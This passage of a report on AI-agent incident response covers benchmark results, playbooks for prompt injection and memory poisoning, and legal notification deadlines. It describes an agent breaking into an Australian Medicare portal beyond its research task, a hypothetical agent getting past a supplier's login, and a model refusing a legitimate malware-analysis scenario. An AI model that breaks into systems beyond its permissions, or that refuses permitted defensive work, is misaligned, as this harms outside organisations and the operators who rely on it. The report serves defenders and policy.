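The percentages are shares of the available points. Every model did better at detection than at planning, and none found and repaired everything on any server. The plans often began correctly, for example by stopping a malicious process or deleting a file, but left out later steps such as replacing leaked credentials, blocking the attacker's outgoing connection or checking that the business service still worked.

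A written checklist is meant to prevent this kind of omission, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether one would have helped. The servers in their study had suffered conventional attacks, many of which installed software to mine cryptocurrency. None of the scenarios involved a poisoned agent memory or a delegation chain. The grading may also be unreliable because the three judges were among the models tested. The tested models predate Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do better.

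Opus 4.7 leads only because its average leaves out a scenario it refused to attempt, which involved a malicious software package. Scoring that scenario as zero would lower its averages to 71.1% and 59.1%, behind Opus 4.6 on detection and Sonnet 4.5 on planning. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that safety guardrails can block defenders in this way, and suggest arranging access to an alternative model before an incident. The wholesaler could check whether its chosen model will analyse phishing emails by testing it on an old one.

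An AI responder also has to read the attacker's text, which may contain instructions for it. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used in investigations, and suggests isolated environments as one protection. The wholesaler could let an AI responder search logs and draft the list of affected payments, but a person should check the list. The responder should not be able to restart other agents or release money.

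### New playbooks or added steps

Meghnagi and colleagues argue that AI systems break three assumptions behind ordinary incident response: that a system behaves predictably, that a patch can fix a vulnerability, and that the evidence is in familiar places such as system logs and disk images. Yet they advise firms to extend their existing programme over 90 days rather than rebuild it. Firms would spend the first 30 days on an inventory and logging, the next 30 on containment playbooks and roles, and the last 30 on exercises and regression tests. Gekker and colleagues also suggest adapting existing practices to AI.

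How much a firm has to add to its existing response plans depends on the failure. For a hostile component, it can use its malware procedure and add a search for tasks that had the tool's description in context. For harm without an attacker, it can use its data-recovery plan and add a review of the agent's permissions. A delegation-chain compromise resembles credential theft, but the firm also has to map what the agents passed on. Injection and memory poisoning need the most new material, because an ordinary plan has no steps for searching agents' contexts, working out when a false memory was stored, or testing a system whose behavior varies between runs.

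If the playbooks are completely separate, responders may pick the wrong one in the first hour, and five documents that repeat the same containment steps can start to contradict each other after a few updates. A better approach is one common plan that ends when the agents have stopped, followed by a short branch for each kind of failure, each with a named decision-maker.

Meghnagi and colleagues also recommend a containment playbook for every AI system in production. A company with 40 agents would need 200 playbooks if it wrote one for each combination of agent and failure. It could instead write one sheet per agent, listing its owner, tools, credentials and stop controls, and use these with the five branches, for a total of 45 documents. A change to one agent's tools would then affect only one document. The wholesaler could start with the sheets for its payment agents and the branches for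 injection and memory poisoning, where its existing plan is likely to help least.

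## Whom to notify, and when

Legal deadlines for notification may already be running when the wholesaler's staff stop the agents on 2 June, even though the staff don't yet know how the false account number got into the agent's memory. Most of these deadlines start when a firm learns of a breach or a serious disruption, not when it finds the cause.

### Four sets of deadlines

The EU's GDPR covers breaches of personal data. NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and food. DORA is an EU regulation for banks, insurers and other financial firms. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents. As originally adopted, the rules set these deadlines:

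| Rule | Reportable event | What starts the clock | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | The firm becomes aware of the breach. | 72 hours to tell the authority; "without undue delay" to tell the people affected, if the risk to them is high |
| NIS2 | an incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | The firm becomes aware of the significant incident. | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and one month after that for a final report |
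| DORA | a major incident in a financial firm's IT | The firm classifies the incident as major. | 4 hours after classification, and at most 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of the incident; further reports follow |
| SEC | a material cybersecurity incident | The company decides that the incident is material. | four business days; the company may not unreasonably delay the decision |

A firm should check the current legal texts before copying these figures into a plan. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending GDPR's notification deadline from 72 hours to 96 and limiting the duty to notify to high-risk breaches. Member states implement NIS2 through their own laws, which can differ in detail.

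All four rules can apply even when there is no attacker. GDPR, for example, covers accidental loss of personal data, so a deletion like the one by Replit's agent could be a reportable breach.

### Applying the rules to the €8,400 payment

The wholesaler's loss would probably trigger none of these duties. A company's account number isn't normally personal data. If the cardboard supplier were a sole trader, the number would be personal data, and the false entry could count as an unlawful alteration. But the likely result for the supplier is a late payment, so the wholesaler might only have to record the breach internally.

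The answer changes if staff find that the customer-service agent also sent the thief a list of customers' names and phone numbers. If they discover this at 11:40 on 2 June, the 72 hours end at 11:40 on 5 June. The period starts at the discovery rather than on 3 March, when the thief's email arrived, because nobody at the firm knew about the breach then.

NIS2 could apply if the wholesaler trades in food and has at least 50 employees, but a loss of €8,400 and a few days of manual work are unlikely to count as severe. DORA doesn't apply because the wholesaler isn't a financial firm. The SEC's rule would apply only if the wholesaler's shares were listed in the United States, and even then the loss would hardly be material.

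The wholesaler still has people to notify, starting with its bank, because the chance of recovering a payment falls quickly. It should also tell the cardboard supplier why its money is missing and warn the other suppliers whose names the thief used. The firm should check its insurance policy and its contract with the agent's vendor, since either may set its own deadline for giving notice.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

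Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) to report serious incidents. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the main high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The rules defining a high-risk system are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so it is debatable how much Article 73 requires before those dates.

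Providers normally report to a national authority. If a system runs on the provider's own general-purpose model, incident reports go to the EU's AI Office instead, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models also have a separate duty to report serious incidents to that office.

Under the Act as adopted, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider generally has 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it, with shorter limits for the gravest cases. Pustozerova and colleagues stress that the duty to report arises from such harm, not from a compromise alone. This is because the Act grew out of product-safety law, which protects people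 from faulty products. Whether someone got in matters more in cybersecurity law, which protects systems from attackers.

An agent that scores job applications would normally be high-risk. If a poisoned memory made it reject applicants of one ethnic group, the provider would probably have to report a breach of anti-discrimination law. If hidden text in a CV made it approve one unqualified candidate, the provider would probably have nothing to report, even though the attacker had controlled the agent just as fully.

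Article 73 would also not have required a report on EchoLeak, because nobody found a victim. Nor does it require one for attacks that staff stop in time. The wholesaler falls outside the article because it uses its agents rather than providing them, and because an invoice agent is unlikely to be high-risk. A firm can therefore lose money through a poisoned agent without having to report it to an authority under the AI Act or any of the other four rules.

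### The Medicare portal case

The intrusion at an Australian government health portal shows what can happen when an agent harms an outside organisation and the agent's operator decides when to tell it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026.

OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

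No source gives the exact day OpenAI discovered the intrusion, but the accounts don't conflict. OpenAI said it learned of the access in August, according to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The tabled documents show that its security team, while reviewing past agent runs, had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to find the intrusion, then at least another 29 to report it.

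OpenAI's email notice reached Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2:42 am on 10 September. It went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the intrusion. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations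 worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

A separate government review led to 18 recommendations, which the government accepted on 10 November without publishing the findings behind them. The third is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This creates no duty to report yet, and the government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

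It is less clear whether OpenAI broke existing law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which does not establish that no law was broken.

### When the cause is still unknown

A firm doesn't need to know the root cause of a breach to meet GDPR's 72-hour notification deadline. Kroll warns, perhaps rightly, that tracing the cause in that time is nearly impossible when 50 or more agents are involved. The first notice describes the breach, its likely consequences and the firm's response, with approximate numbers where possible, and the firm may supply the rest in stages. An early warning under NIS2 requires even less, mainly whether the firm suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect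 other countries.

The notice should separate what staff have confirmed from what they suspect, and name the logs they have checked, because early reassurances can turn out to be wrong. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister said in September that the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". The later timeline describes a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

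### When another company is harmed

Under GDPR, a vendor that handles personal data on a customer's behalf must notify the customer of a breach without undue delay, and the customer then decides whether to notify the authority. In a theft like the one at Salesloft Drift, each customer would have to make its own assessment and meet its own deadline.

No comparable rule clearly covers a firm whose agent breaks into someone else's system. Okaz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such intrusions. If the wholesaler's agent gets around the login on a supplier's customer portal while looking for a missing invoice, the supplier's security software may have recorded nothing unusual, so the wholesaler may be the only one that knows.

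The company should contact the supplier's security staff the same day, by telephone and in writing, and ask them to confirm receipt. OpenAI's email went unread because OpenAI neither telephoned nor asked for confirmation. The message should give the times of access, the accounts and network addresses the agent used, what it read or changed, and how it got in. The supplier can then search its own logs and fix the weakness. The two firms may want to agree on when to go public, but the company shouldn't delay the private warning until they do.

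### What to leave out of a report

A report should disclose much less than the agent's full log, which may contain other suppliers' contracts, employees' messages and working passwords. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public reports, technical reconstruction and court cases, and recommend fixed categories instead of free text in standard reports. A public report might state only that an outside email planted a false memory and led to one wrong payment. The cardboard supplier also needs details such as the email's date, the false account number and the affected invoices, but not the rest of the agent's context.

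If a firm has to report incidents, someone could attack it to make it disclose confidential information. A person should check any report an AI agent drafts from the log, since the log may contain the hostile text.

### The dispute over mandatory reporting

The main argument for a legal duty to notify is that some victims can't detect the harm themselves. A GDPR-style deadline of 72 hours would have required a warning to Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived. Reports would also help other firms that use the same model or connector, and give insurers and researchers incident data they now lack. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

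One objection to mandatory reporting is that it would produce too many reports. If 10,000 firms each caught one hostile email a week and had to report it, authorities would receive 520,000 reports a year, nearly all about attacks that failed. Pustozerova and colleagues also worry that the paperwork could itself cause failures. This is a strong argument against reporting every attempted injection, but a weak one against reporting the few that cause real harm.

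A duty to report incidents could also discourage firms from looking for them. A deadline that starts when a firm becomes aware of an incident doesn't limit how long the incident can go undetected, and a firm with poor logs would have less to report. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because it searched its old records, and the week before the October hearing it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on such reviews. Few firms would pay for a search that might expose them to prosecution.

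The Australian recommendations could both encourage and deter prompt disclosure. Bot Mutiny reports that officials were urged to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents promptly, and to consider a criminal offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The two measures can work together if a prompt report counts in the company's favour, but the government hasn't yet said how they would interact.

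Pustozerova and colleagues note that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to under-reporting, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. EU aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, and protects those who report by removing identifying details and avoiding punishment. But this model may not transfer easily to AI agents, because airlines are few and closely supervised, while almost any company can run an agent.

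The evidence best supports a narrow duty to notify. It would require a short first notice within days of a consequential incident or any case in which an agent enters someone else's system. Near misses would be left to protected voluntary reports. The duty would also have to apply to companies that use agents. Most of the obligations Australia is considering fall on AI developers, so they would not require the wholesaler to tell its supplier about the portal.
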